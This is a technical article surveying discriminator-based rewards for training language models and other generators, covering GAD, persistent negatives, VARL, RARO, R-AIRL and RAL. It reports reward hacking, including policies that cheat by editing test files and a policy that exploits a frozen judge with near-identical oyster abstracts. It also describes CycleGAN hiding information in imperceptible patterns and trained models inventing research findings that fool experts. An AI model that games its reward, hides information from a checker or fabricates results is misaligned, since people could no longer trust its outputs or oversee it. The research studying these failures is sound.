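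*D^2-OPD* (2026) explains why the direction can be trusted. If a teacher solves a KL-penalised problem that started from the reference model, the log ratio between the two models measures how valuable each action is for that problem, up to a term that doesn't depend on the action. Moving further along the ratio then continues the teacher's training.

When a discriminator compares human demonstrations with a robot's attempts, its ratio reflects skill along with every other difference between the two. A policy that overshoots therefore exaggerates the operators' pauses as readily as their grasping.

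### A frozen discriminator that worked

Frozen discriminators sometimes work. Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, used one to improve four image generators already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained a discriminator to tell real photographs from the generators' images, froze it and used its logit as the reward, with a KL penalty for diverging from the original generator. The discriminator was a single linear layer on top of DINOv2, a pretrained image network whose weights stayed fixed, so it could use only differences that DINOv2's features represent.

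They measured the results with the Fréchet distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images in a network's feature space. On the SiT generator, the standard version of this distance fell from 9.38 to 2.62. Scores from four preference reward models not used in training also rose on all four generators.

The best exponent 1/β was between 5 and 10, although the theoretical value is 1. At 20, the generator covered less of the variety in the real photographs, and by 40 it had collapsed. Beltran-Velez and colleagues say that values above 1 often make the reinforcement learning work better.

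The scale of the logit may be another reason. For the larger exponents they added a gradient penalty, which flattens the discriminator's score. A flattened logit understates the true log ratio, so it needs a larger multiplier to have the same effect. This fits their finding that a small penalty prevented collapse at an exponent of 10 but made results worse at an exponent of 1. *D^2-OPD* notes more generally that the distance from the teacher depends on the size of the log ratios as well as on the coefficient. Setting β to 1 is therefore right only for a well-calibrated discriminator. Someone using a frozen discriminator has to try several values of β and watch for a loss of variety.

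Restricting the discriminator to pretrained features also helped. A version with the same architecture but trained from scratch on the images reached 95% accuracy on held-out data, yet gave the worst results of the four designs compared. It could probably identify generated images from artefacts that have little to do with how good an image looks.

### Generative Adversarial Distillation

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) has the best-known comparison of frozen and co-trained discriminators for language models. Its method, Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), trains a student to imitate a teacher using the teacher's text, without access to its token probabilities. Ma and colleagues later built their persistent-negatives method on GAD.

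The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, and the students were five open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Ye and colleagues collected the teacher's answers to 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a data set of real conversations with chatbots. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra output that gives one number for a whole answer. Training then has two stages:

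1. For one pass through the data, fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers, and train the discriminator to score those answers above the student's.
2. For two more passes, have the student write eight answers to each prompt, reward each answer with its discriminator score, and keep updating the discriminator on the new answers.

To test freezing, they fine-tuned a student for one pass, then trained a discriminator on its answers for two passes. They froze this discriminator and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student was hacking the reward with answers of up to 1,300 tokens, while the teacher's answers on the LMSYS test set average 329. When they trained the discriminator alongside the student, they saw no reward hacking over what they call "thousands of training steps". The full run lasts about 2,400 steps, including a warm-up that takes up roughly a third of them.

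Errors on unfamiliar answers could explain the frozen discriminator's failure, because it had probably seen few answers of 1,300 tokens. But a score without such errors could have failed in a similar way. Students fine-tuned on the teacher's answers averaged about 320 tokens on the test set, close to the numbers in the length example, and the KL weight in GAD is only 0.001. The comparison with that example is loose because GRPO rescales the rewards, which changes the effective KL penalty. Repeating the frozen run with a much larger KL weight would help distinguish the two explanations.

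The table shows the main results on the LMSYS test set. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, graded each answer against one of its own, and a score of 50 means it rated the two equally good.

| Student | Before training | Fine-tuned on teacher answers | GAD | GAD answer length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 414 |
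| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 439 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 372 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 395 |

The teacher scored 51.7, so the largest student roughly matched it. On three sets of prompts from other sources, GAD also did better than fine-tuning. In almost all comparisons by human annotators, GAD won more than half the time and lost less than 30% of the time.

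The co-trained students' answers on this test set still became 11–36% longer with training, and all were longer than the teacher's. Ye and colleagues chose the saved version of each model partly because its answer length was acceptable, so the published students may understate how much answers lengthened during training. If GPT-4o favours longer answers, some of the score gain comes from length.

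Ma and colleagues retrained GAD with two of the students and used three other models as judges. Its average lead over fine-tuning ranged from 0.1 to 2.4 points across the students and judges. Their runs had about half as many adversarial steps as the original runs, so this isn't an exact replication, but GAD's advantage clearly depends on which model is the judge.

### Cycling and mode collapse

Co-training can correct an overshoot because the density ratio changes with the policy. If the student from the first example now uses style A 98.5% of the time, a retrained discriminator scores A below B, since the student uses A more often than the teacher does.

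The correction can itself overshoot, however. Suppose each round trains the discriminator to its optimum and then trains the policy to its optimum, with a KL penalty toward the policy from the start of that round:

- With β = 1, the student reaches the teacher's 80% in the first round and stays there.
- With β = 0.5, it goes from 20% to 98.5%. The gap between the two scores then changes from +2.77 to −2.77, which sends the student back to exactly 20%. It alternates between these two values forever.
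- With β below 0.5, each swing is larger than the one before.

Any β above 0.5 converges in this example. Real training takes small policy steps between discriminator updates, which has much the same effect as a large β. GAIL's limit on the size of each policy update is also useful for this reason.

Mode collapse, in which an image generator produces only a few kinds of image, is closely related. Even a co-trained discriminator is frozen between updates. If a generator trains for long enough against this temporarily fixed score without any constraint, it approaches the last row of the overshoot table and produces only the highest-scoring image. Goodfellow and colleagues warned of this in 2014. The next discriminator update lowers that image's score, and the generator may move to another one. It can go through many kinds of image this way without producing all of them at once.

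Ye and colleagues found a milder version of this in a toy experiment. The teacher's distribution had several peaks, but the student could represent only one bell curve. A student fine-tuned on the teacher's samples spread its probability across all the outcomes, while a GAD student concentrated on the peaks it could reach. They consider this an advantage. It may well be one for a small chatbot, because an answer halfway between two good answers can be worse than either. It would be a drawback for a model that has to generate varied test data.

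### Persistent negatives

Co-trained discriminators can also forget, because once the policy stops giving a bad answer, training no longer keeps that answer's score low. Ma and colleagues give the example of a student that switches from hallucinating to refusing. Hallucinating may later earn a high reward again.

Ma and colleagues address this by keeping some old answers as negatives. A pool stores the 4,096 most recent comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, the teacher's answer and a student's answer. Half of every discriminator batch comes from this pool and half from the current student. The batch size doesn't change, so the method requires no extra discriminator training. The student's own update uses only fresh answers. Ma and colleagues note that earlier work on image generation and imitation learning used similar buffers.

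In their two-style example, the current student uses style A 20% of the time, and the pool contains the two styles equally often. The negatives are then 35% A and 65% B. The gap between the two scores falls from log 16, or 2.77, to

log( (0.8 / 0.35) / (0.2 / 0.65) ) = log 7.43 ≈ 2.01

The discriminator still prefers A, but it reacts less to one unusual version of the student. With only two styles, this wouldn't change the training much, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group and removes most of the difference in their size. With more kinds of answer, the pool changes some reward gaps more than others, which does affect the student.

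Old negatives also bias the reward. Suppose the student now uses style A 80% of the time, matching the teacher, but half of the negatives date from when it used A only 20% of the time. The negatives are then split evenly between A and B, so the discriminator still scores A 1.39 above B and keeps pushing the student toward A when it should have stopped. Ma and colleagues prove that the pool makes the reward more accurate if the reduction in noise outweighs this bias, but they assume the condition holds rather than measuring it. Their pool covers only the last 16 steps, which limits the bias but also means that the discriminator no longer trains on failures that disappeared hundreds of steps ago.

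In tests with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B as students, persistent negatives raised the average score by 1.0 to 2.0 points over GAD, depending on the student and the judge. The method beat GAD in all 24 combinations of student, judge and test set, although these share many of the same prompts and answers. In one pair of runs, the discriminator's accuracy on fresh answers also varied less with persistent negatives, and it fell below 50% once rather than six times. This is decent evidence for a modest improvement, but it doesn't establish that less forgetting was the cause, since steadier rewards could help for other reasons.

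### Discriminators too strong to teach

A discriminator can also remain so much stronger than the policy that its score offers little guidance. Ye and colleagues found signs of this when they varied GAD's design. Skipping the 7-billion-parameter student's warm-up lowered its score from 50.8 to 49.7, which they attribute to the discriminator easily telling the student from the teacher. Skipping the discriminator's warm-up instead lowered the score to 49.0, slightly below plain fine-tuning. Replacing the 3-billion-parameter student's discriminator with one of 7 billion parameters lowered that student's score from 48.9 to 47.8. They conclude that the student and discriminator need to be well matched.

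High discriminator accuracy doesn't reliably indicate this problem, though. In the GAD run that Ma and colleagues monitored, the discriminator picked out the teacher's answer 89% of the time on average. The student could still learn from it, because a discriminator that ranks every teacher answer above every student answer can also rank the student's answers usefully against each other.

Experiments with TAD, Zhu and Wang's robot-training method, show that discriminator accuracy can be a poor guide to the policy's success. One run had 99.8% discriminator accuracy and a success rate of about 26%. Zhu and Wang then weakened the discriminator by cutting its updates from 100 per step to 8. Its accuracy settled between 70% and 80%, which many practitioners would consider healthy, but the success rate didn't change. The first completed run with joint positions alone, which also had a new reward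 formula and regularisation, was no more successful at an accuracy of about 78%.

With the same discriminator design and a higher policy learning rate, the success rate reached 68.8%. At the original low learning rate, even a method with access to the teacher's action probabilities had reached only 28.1%. The policy's small updates were therefore probably limiting both methods, and further adjustments to the discriminator might not have helped. These runs cover one task and differ in several settings, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

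In another run, they replaced the reward with random noise, and success during training still peaked at 42%. They never evaluated that policy separately, but the peak is a reason not to judge a learned reward by the best point on a noisy training curve.

The best TAD policy put the object on the plate at some point in 76.6% of attempts, but the object was still there at the end in only 58.6%. In one recorded attempt by an earlier version, the arm placed the object correctly, then picked it up and took it off the plate. The discriminator scored single snapshots of the joints, which don't show whether the task is already complete. The method that used the teacher's probabilities reached 81.6% and 59.4% on the same two measures, with a fifth as many practice attempts.

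### Information hidden in imperceptible detail

Retraining a discriminator doesn't help with differences that it keeps missing. One example is CycleGAN, a system that learns to translate between two kinds of image without matched pairs. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One generator turned photographs into maps, and a second turned maps back into photographs. Two discriminators, one for each kind of image, trained alongside the generators.

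The generators also had to minimise a cycle-consistency loss, which measures how much a photograph changes after being turned into a map and back. They couldn't satisfy this loss with an ordinary map, because it doesn't record details such as the colour of a roof or the position of every tree, so many different photographs correspond to the same map.

The reconstructed photographs were nonetheless almost identical to the originals. In one example, a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared exactly, although the map showed that area as solid grey. The first generator had encoded the missing details in the map as a faint, rapidly varying pattern, and the second had learned to decode it. Changing the map's pixels by about 3 levels out of 256 ruined the reconstruction, as did saving the map as a compressed JPEG.

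The cycle-consistency loss drove the generator to hide a pattern in its maps. The map discriminator was meant to make the maps look real, and to the eye they did. But the hidden pattern distinguished generated maps from real ones, and it became visible when Chu and colleagues amplified the contrast. An ideal discriminator would have used the pattern to recognise every generated map, but this one never stopped the generator from using it, even though the discriminator trained throughout.

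So the generator used the trick to reduce a different loss, not to maximise the discriminator's score, and the discriminator failed to prevent it. The trick was easy to find because gradients passed directly from the second generator to the first and showed how every pixel should change. Chu and colleagues also found that the second generator became more sensitive to tiny changes during training, so the two generators were in effect cooperating.

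They suggest giving the map an extra channel for the missing information, which would remove the need to hide it. Compressing the maps or adding slight noise before the second generator receives them might also work, because both destroyed the hidden pattern in their tests.

### A discriminator that restrains another reward

A discriminator can also help keep a policy from hacking another reward. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to accompany a live melody, choosing each chord before hearing the note it would accompany. The main reward came from networks that scored how well the chords fit the melody, and policies learned to exploit this reward by repeating a few safe chords. One musician complained that such a system "just keeps giving me the same two chords".

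Wu and colleagues added a discriminator that compares the model's chord sequences with those in real songs. The full reward is the sum of three parts:

reward = fit with the melody + penalties for breaking rules − log(1 − D)

The rules penalise invalid sequences, long silences, early stopping and repeated chords. The discriminator trains on a restricted schedule to keep it from getting too far ahead of the policy. For the first 200 policy updates, it trains once every five updates. After that, it trains only when its part of the reward has averaged more than 1.0 over the last three policy updates, which corresponds to a score of about 0.63 and means the policy is fooling it. In a run of 1,000 policy updates, the discriminator trained 67 times, only 27 of them after the first 200 policy updates. The method is therefore closer to a frozen discriminator with occasional corrections than to ordinary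 co-training.

In the next table, harmony is the share of time that the melody note belongs to the chord, and diversity is roughly the number of distinct patterns in the model's output.

| System | Harmony, test songs | Diversity, test songs | Harmony, unfamiliar collection | Diversity, unfamiliar collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
| Reinforcement learning without the discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
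| Reinforcement learning with the discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| The original songs | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

The discriminator restored about two-thirds of the diversity that reinforcement learning had removed on the test songs, and about 40% on the unfamiliar collection. Harmony rose slightly on both. The comparison is fair because the middle two rows differ only in the discriminator's reward. Results were similar across three training runs and with a second reinforcement learning algorithm.

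Twelve experienced musicians also played with the system and rated it above an earlier one, ReaLchords, for how quickly it adapted and how much control they felt they had. That difference is harder to attribute to the discriminator, since the version of ReaLchords in the study was also trained on less data and had no bonus for varied output.

When the discriminator received the melody as well as the chords, diversity on the test songs fell to 23.5 and harmony to 0.467. Wu and colleagues suspect that the discriminator memorised particular pairs of melody and chords. Doubling the weight of the discriminator's reward lowered harmony to 0.456, as the policy followed the melody less closely.

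The discriminator couldn't replace the rules either. When Wu and colleagues removed all the penalties, the policy produced sequences that weren't valid music notation, such as chords that continued without having started. Real songs never contain these errors, so a good discriminator should recognise them easily.

The reward formula may explain why this wasn't enough. The value of −log(1 − D) can't fall below zero, so a sequence that the discriminator scores as certainly fake only loses that part of the reward, which is worth about one point when the policy is doing well. A policy that gains more than that from the other rewards still ends up with a higher total. The logit has no lower bound and could impose a much larger penalty, but very large rewards can cause instability. For an error that a program can check, an explicit penalty is simpler. Restoring only the penalty for invalid sequences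 made the policy produce valid ones again, with a harmony of 0.488 and a diversity of 25.1.

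## Whether a discriminator learns what makes an answer good

A discriminator trained only to tell where answers came from may reward answers for resembling the reference, even when they are bad. But good reference answers are also better than a weak policy's answers, and the discriminator could learn to reward that difference. Two groups training language models got opposite results. In July 2026, one reported that a discriminator alone did not make its model more accurate. In October, the other reported that a discriminator alone trained models about as well as a program that checks every answer. Both groups ran an experiment on the same arithmetic puzzle.

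### The curriculum hypothesis

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) makes the optimistic case. A discriminator starts with cues that are easy to detect, such as length, formatting and word choice. As the policy learns to match these cues, they stop distinguishing its answers from the reference answers. The discriminator then has to find subtler differences, and eventually the most useful one left may be that the reference answers are correct. Bou and colleagues call this process a curriculum.

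Suppose 95% of reference answers use a certain layout and 99% are correct, while the policy uses the layout 20% of the time and is correct 30% of the time. If layout and correctness are independent, an optimal discriminator adds 4.33 to the logit for the layout and 5.44 for a correct answer. Once the policy uses the layout as often as the references do, the layout adds nothing, but a correct answer still adds 5.44 if the policy's accuracy hasn't changed. The amount added for a correct answer falls to 2.40 when the policy is correct 90% of the time and reaches zero only at 99%.

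An optimal discriminator would reward correctness from the start, so the curriculum matters only for real networks, which tend to learn easy cues before hard ones. The curriculum works only if the policy can copy the superficial differences and the discriminator can recognise a correct answer. The robot arm didn't meet the first condition because it couldn't change its gripper's colour. A language model can easily change the layout of its answers, which is a good reason to expect better results with text.

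### Imitators weaker than the expert

Paul Christiano's essay *Against mimicry*, published on Arbital, considers a "copycat" AI that predicts what its user would do and does the same. Christiano finds the idea more sensible than it first appears, but "ultimately seriously flawed". His main worry is a model that has to imitate something more capable than itself, such as a person working with a team of AI assistants. The model can't reproduce everything the more capable system does, so it will match whatever it can, which may not include what matters.

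For example, an expert might solve 95% of a set of problems and write "no solution found" for the other 5%. When a weaker policy attempts a problem, its argument always has a small gap. The expert never makes that error, so the discriminator recognises every such attempt and scores it 0. Writing "no solution found" every time scores 0.05/1.05, or about 0.048. This is very low, but it is the best score available to the policy, so the policy stops attempting the problems. A grader might well have preferred an argument with one gap to no argument.

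A preference reward model could learn that judgment, but provenance labels can't encode it. The problem goes away if the policy can eventually match the expert, so the argument is strongest for small models that imitate much larger models or people.

### VARL: a verifier with a discriminator

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, start from the assumption that correctness needs its own reward. Their method, VARL, multiplies a verifier's result by the discriminator's score:

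R(x, y) = [y passes the verifier] · D(φ(y), x)

The bracket is 1 if an answer passes and 0 if it fails, so the discriminator only affects the reward of answers that pass, and it trains only on those. The feature map φ turns an answer y into whatever the designer wants the discriminator to compare. For example, φ might delete the model's reasoning or replace a story with a summary.

Using D itself keeps the reward positive, which matters here. With the logit, a passing answer that scored 0.3 would earn −0.85, less than the 0 for a wrong answer, so the policy could gain by failing. (Damani and colleagues say that D minimises the Vincze–Le Cam divergence rather than KL(p ‖ m), because they consider the average reward under an optimal discriminator instead of a single policy update.)

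They tested VARL on three tasks:

| Task | Verifier | What the discriminator compares | Success before | Success with VARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing | Unit tests | The fixed program, without the reasoning | 50% | 65% |
| Stories | A language model prefers the story to a human one | A summary of plot, characters, coherence, style and originality | 2% | 22% |
| Countdown-Code | A test file that the policy can edit | The submitted files, without the reasoning | 20% | 60% |

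In bug fixing, the reference answers were human repairs to programs from coding competitions. People usually change only a few lines. A policy trained on the unit tests alone became about as accurate as VARL, but it rewrote programs from scratch despite an instruction in its prompt not to. VARL's edits were similar in size to human ones.

For stories, the verifier was also a learned judge, and a policy trained on it alone won slightly more comparisons than VARL did. However, more than half of that policy's stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, and about 30% were overwritten. VARL's stories stayed much closer to the human mix. The feature map was important for this because, when the discriminator read the full stories, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories rose and fell during training.

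Countdown-Code gives the policy three or four numbers and a target. The policy must write an expression that uses every number once and reaches the target. It returns both its solution and the file that tests it, so it can easily pass by editing the test. Policies that were fine-tuned first and then trained on the test result cheated more than 96% of the time, even with a KL penalty, while policies trained with VARL cheated about 1% of the time.

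That result is better than the theory predicts, given that 10% of the reference solutions also cheated. Once the policy cheats in only 1% of its passing answers, an optimal discriminator should score a cheat at 0.91 and an honest solution at 0.48, which would bring the cheating back. The discriminator may never have learned those scores, because the run lasted only about 117 updates and its training paused whenever its accuracy was above 80%. I would not count on the same protection in a longer run with flawed references.

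Damani and colleagues also trained policies on the discriminator's score with no verifier. In bug fixing, these policies learned to make small edits but became no more accurate. On Countdown-Code, they rarely cheated but hardly improved at the puzzle. In story writing, they won only slightly more comparisons. Damani and colleagues explain that small edits are visible in the reference repairs, whereas "correctness is only implicit". The discriminator had not learned to recognise correct programs, so it could not replace a verifier.

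This looks like the copycat's problem, since the policy matched the easy part of the expert's behaviour and missed the hard part. But the policy could have done better, because the same model reached about 65% when the unit tests counted towards the reward. The discriminator's reward didn't lead it to that improvement.

### RARO: comparing two answers

Showing the discriminator a reference answer next to the policy's can make correctness easier to judge. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) does this with a method called RARO. Its discriminator, called a critic, reads a question and two answers, one from an expert and one from the policy, without being told which is which. It reasons in writing, then picks the answer it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. The critic and the policy are the same language model with different prompts, and reinforcement learning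 trains both roles.

On mathematics problems, the rewards are:

| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Declares a tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |

A critic that maximises its reward should declare a tie whenever it is less than 55% sure which answer is the reference. If the problem has one right answer and the policy finds it, the two answers are the same and the critic can't do better than 50% by choosing, so it declares a tie and the policy earns 0.6. If the answers differ, one of them is probably wrong, and the policy earns nothing if the critic can work out which. The reference answer serves as a partial answer key, even though the critic isn't told which of the two it is.

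On DeepMath, a collection of varied mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 57.5% with RARO. The best other method without a verifier reached 49.3%, and training with a verifier reached 66.2%. On a puzzle like Countdown, which has no test file to edit, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 54.4% with RARO, 57.7% when trained with a verifier, and 40.7% when fine-tuned on the expert's answers.

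Cai and colleagues also tested the 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepMath with parts of the method removed. The full method scored 41.3%. With a critic that saw one answer at a time, it scored 36.9%, barely above the 35.7% from plain fine-tuning. Removing the critic's written reasoning gave 35.9%, because the critic then output a tie every time. When training used no store of old answers, the policy cycled through tricks that each fooled the critic for a while, and the score was 35.4%.

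Some evidence suggests that the critic learned more than who wrote an answer. Cai and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter policy write 16 answers to each problem, then used the critic to judge a knockout tournament among them. The critic could not choose winners by recognising the expert, because the policy wrote all 16 answers, yet the winners were right 68.4% of the time, compared with 57.8% for single answers. The critic may have done this by solving the problems itself in its written reasoning, which would still be useful.

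Poems can't be checked against a correct answer. The 7-billion-parameter model's poems beat human poems in 25.0% of comparisons judged by GPT-5, up from 5.9% with fine-tuning. But the rewards oscillated during training, and Cai and colleagues report that the critic can prefer very different answers at different steps. They couldn't easily reduce its preferences to a stable set of rules. The critic therefore doesn't seem to have been steadily approaching a standard of good poetry, even if the poems improved.

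### R-AIRL: changing the labels

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that provenance labels are good enough and replace them. Their method, R-AIRL, scores a model's written reasoning, and sorts its training examples like this:

- **Positives:** the expert's reasoning, and any reasoning by the policy that reaches the expert's final answer.
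- **Negatives:** reasoning by the policy that reaches a different answer, and expert reasoning with errors added on purpose.

For school mathematics, the added errors included flipped plus and minus signs and slightly altered numbers. With these labels, some positives are in the policy's style and some negatives are in the expert's, so style is a much weaker clue to an answer's label.

Fanconi and colleagues tested how much this matters by training a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model solved 31% of the problems without the rule about matching answers and 56% with it. The rule also raised the correlation between the reward and correctness from 0.18 to 0.47, and adding all the deliberate errors raised it to 0.54. This is the most direct evidence against relying on provenance alone, at least for a small discriminator that reads long passages of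 reasoning.

The larger models trained with R-AIRL came within about three percentage points of training with a verifier on GSM8K. The paper describes R-AIRL as needing no external verifier, which is true in that it needs only the demonstrations. But a GSM8K verifier also works by checking whether two final answers match. The result shows that a discriminator can learn from labels that already encode correctness, but gives little evidence about whether it can discover correctness without them.

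The learned reward can also help find mistakes. When Fanconi and colleagues planted one error in a correct solution, the reward fell most sharply within one token of the error in 48–66% of cases, compared with about 12% by chance. The planted errors changed operators or numbers, much like the errors the discriminator had trained on, so other kinds of mistake may be harder to locate.

### RAL: reference answers as the only reward

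Bou and colleagues returned to provenance labels as the only basis for the reward. In their method, Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), the policy writes out its reasoning and then an answer. The discriminator, which they call a judge, is a separate language model that receives the question and answer but not the reasoning. It outputs one of two letters, for "reference" or "generated", and the probability of the "reference" letter is the policy's reward. Answers in the wrong format earn zero. The discriminator trains alongside the policy, but its training usually pauses when its accuracy gets too high.

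The first experiments used three tasks with checkable answers, and used the checks only to measure progress. The tasks were multiplying two four-digit numbers, Countdown-Code, and working out a molecule's formula, such as C6H12O6, from SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule's structure as a line of text.

| Task | Fine-tuned on reference answers | Trained with a verifier | RAL, discriminator as large as the policy | RAL, largest discriminator |
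|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.005 | 0.938 | 0.861 (0.6 billion parameters) | 0.949 (4 billion) |
| Countdown-Code | 0.449 | 0.858 | 0.718 (1.7 billion) | 0.878 (32 billion) |
| Molecular formulas | 0.945 | 0.679 | 0.773 (8 billion) | 0.816 (32 billion) |

The Countdown-Code numbers are average rewards rather than success rates. A readable but wrong submission earns 0.2, so an average of 0.878 means the policy solved between 85% and 88% of the puzzles.

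RAL's results on multiplication and Countdown-Code are best read as matching the verifier's, since its small lead is within the margin of error and it trained for longer. That is still striking for a reward based only on where an answer came from. The discriminator's scores also tracked how far a wrong product was from the right one, and larger discriminators tracked this more closely.

The fine-tuned models in the first column answered without reasoning because the reference answers contain none. Very few small models can multiply four-digit numbers in one step, so the 0.005 is mostly due to the lack of reasoning. In the chemistry task, where reasoning seems to matter less, fine-tuning beat every reinforcement learning method by a wide margin, so it was the better choice for anyone who only wanted a model that writes molecular formulas.

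RAL also clearly beat the verifier on the chemistry task. Bou and colleagues suggest that a verifier gives no signal when all eight attempts at a question are wrong, while a discriminator can still score the nearest miss highest. This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because a policy they trained on the verifier's result multiplied by the discriminator's score still reached 0.776, even though that reward is also zero for wrong answers.

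### Questions with one right answer

Resemblance was enough for multiplication because every reference answer is the exact product, so the reference distribution puts all its probability on one number. If the policy gives that number with probability q, an optimal discriminator scores it at 1/(1 + q) and every other answer at 0. The right answer scores 0.91 when the policy gives it 10% of the time and 0.53 when the policy gives it 90% of the time. The optimal discriminator is therefore a verifier whose score for the right answer falls as the policy improves, and GRPO removes most of the effect of this change in scale.

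A product written in digits leaves almost no room for style. An answer can look like the reference only if it is correct or has an error the discriminator can't detect.

A Countdown-Code puzzle can have several solutions, and GPT-5.5, which wrote the references, presumably tends to arrange expressions in certain ways. The discriminator could give a low score to a correct solution that is arranged differently. This may be why its accuracy stayed above chance on Countdown-Code but approached 50% on multiplication.

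It is less clear what the discriminators learned. The multiplication run was long enough to show each of the 20,000 training questions about 19 times, so the discriminator may have memorised some of the products. This doesn't undermine the policy's results, because memorised answers still provide a good reward and the policy's accuracy was measured on new questions. But a discriminator that had only memorised answers couldn't judge answers to new questions. Testing it on products it had never seen would show whether it can.

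### Why VARL and RAL disagree

Countdown-Code is the best place to compare the two results, because both groups trained a policy on it with a discriminator as the only reward.

| | VARL's run without the verifier | RAL |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | Qwen3, 1.7 billion |
| Discriminator | 3 billion | 1.7 to 32 billion |
| Policy updates | About 117 | 4,000 to pass the verifier's score |
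| Reference solutions | 10% cheat | A program checked all of them |
| Discriminator's input | Both files | The expression, and whether the test file changed |

Discriminator size matters. When Bou and colleagues changed only the discriminator, the score rose from 0.718 to 0.878. But size can't explain the whole disagreement. With its smallest discriminator, which was no larger than the policy, just as in VARL, RAL still did far better than fine-tuning.

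Training length is probably a bigger part of the answer. VARL's run used the same policy learning rate as RAL's but ended after about 3% of the updates that RAL needed to pass the verifier. VARL's policies improved quickly when they had a verifier, so 117 updates can be enough when the reward is right from the start, but a discriminator first has to learn what to reward. Longer training doesn't help every discriminator, though, since Bou and colleagues found that the smaller ones stopped helping or made the policy worse.

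VARL's discriminator also had more room to judge answers by style than RAL's did. It read whole files, including their incidental formatting. RAL's saw an arithmetic expression and a note about the test file, so the designers had removed most of the possible shortcuts. The prompt also told it that a valid solution uses each number once and reaches the target. For multiplication, it described the reference as the exact product. RAL's discriminators trained on provenance labels, but they didn't have to learn what a good answer was from the examples alone.

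Bug fixing gives a discriminator much more room than Countdown-Code does to separate human answers from the policy's without judging correctness. A broken program has many correct repairs, and human programmers have recognisable habits. To judge correctness, the discriminator would have to work out whether a program runs correctly just by reading it, which is far harder than noticing the size of the edit. I suspect that a larger discriminator and a longer run would help less here than on Countdown-Code, but neither RAL's nor VARL's experiments test this. Training RAL's 32-billion-parameter discriminator on VARL's bug-fixing data for several thousand updates, with whole programs as input and no verifier, would do so.

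### The frozen judge and the oysters

Bou and colleagues then moved to tasks without a right answer. They asked an 8-billion-parameter model to write a believable research paper abstract but didn't name a field. The 5,000 reference abstracts were all medical or biomedical, so the policy could learn the topic only from its reward.

One version used a frozen judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which had not trained on the references. Haiku saw a real abstract alongside a generated one and had to pick the real one. The prompt described the real papers as medical and biomedical. The policy received a reward of 1 if Haiku picked the generated abstract and 0 otherwise.

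The reward rose steadily during training. By the end, 125 of the 128 abstracts the researchers inspected were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters, which isn't a biomedical topic. They were full of measurements and significance tests, and no two were worded the same, so a search for duplicated text would have missed the problem. The policy had found a kind of abstract that Haiku classified as real, and the reward gave it no incentive to write anything else.

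With RAL and a co-trained 14-billion-parameter discriminator, nearly all the abstracts became biomedical. Their variety fell at first, then returned to about its starting level. A co-trained discriminator would quickly learn to detect an excess of abstracts about oysters, because few of the reference abstracts are about them.

This is good evidence that RAL can teach a policy a topic that isn't in the prompt. It is weaker evidence about the effect of freezing the discriminator, because Haiku also differed from the other discriminator in size, in how it scored answers and in not having been trained on the reference set. A fairer comparison would train the 14-billion-parameter discriminator on the references first and then freeze it, as Ye and colleagues did in their GAD experiment with a frozen discriminator.

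### Grant abstracts and invented findings

In the last experiment, the policy received the title of a research grant from the US National Institutes of Health and wrote the abstract. The policy had 32 billion parameters and the discriminator had 235 billion. Old outputs stayed in the discriminator's training data, and a slowly updated copy of the discriminator supplied the rewards, to keep them from changing too abruptly.

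Evaluators saw a title with two abstracts, one real and one generated, and had to say which was generated. The human evaluators had a PhD in a biomedical field or were studying for one. A rate of 50% means the evaluators did no better than guessing.

| Model | Fooled human experts | Fooled five language models, on average |
|---|---|---|
| RAL | 55% | 35% |
| The same model before RAL | 44% | At most 4% |
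| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 0% |

The margin of error on the 55% is about nine points, so the experts may have been guessing. The starting model was already hard for them to spot. The gain against the five language models is much larger. None of them was used in training, so this gain can't come only from fooling one particular discriminator.

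Bou and colleagues read a sample of the abstracts and found that the arguments had become more coherent. Later abstracts gave hypotheses based on preliminary findings, aims that would test them, and experiments to rule out other explanations. A real applicant needs to do all of this, so the policy did learn something about what makes a grant abstract good.

However, the policy had only a title to work from, and it invented the preliminary findings. One abstract, on acute kidney injury, reports that "our preliminary studies demonstrated" a benefit in mice and that the new treatment worked better than an existing drug candidate. The real abstract for that title describes a different treatment, made from tellurium and a plant compound. Another generated abstract reports discovering a protein that young blood stem cells need. Both generated abstracts fooled all five language models and most of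 the human experts who saw them.

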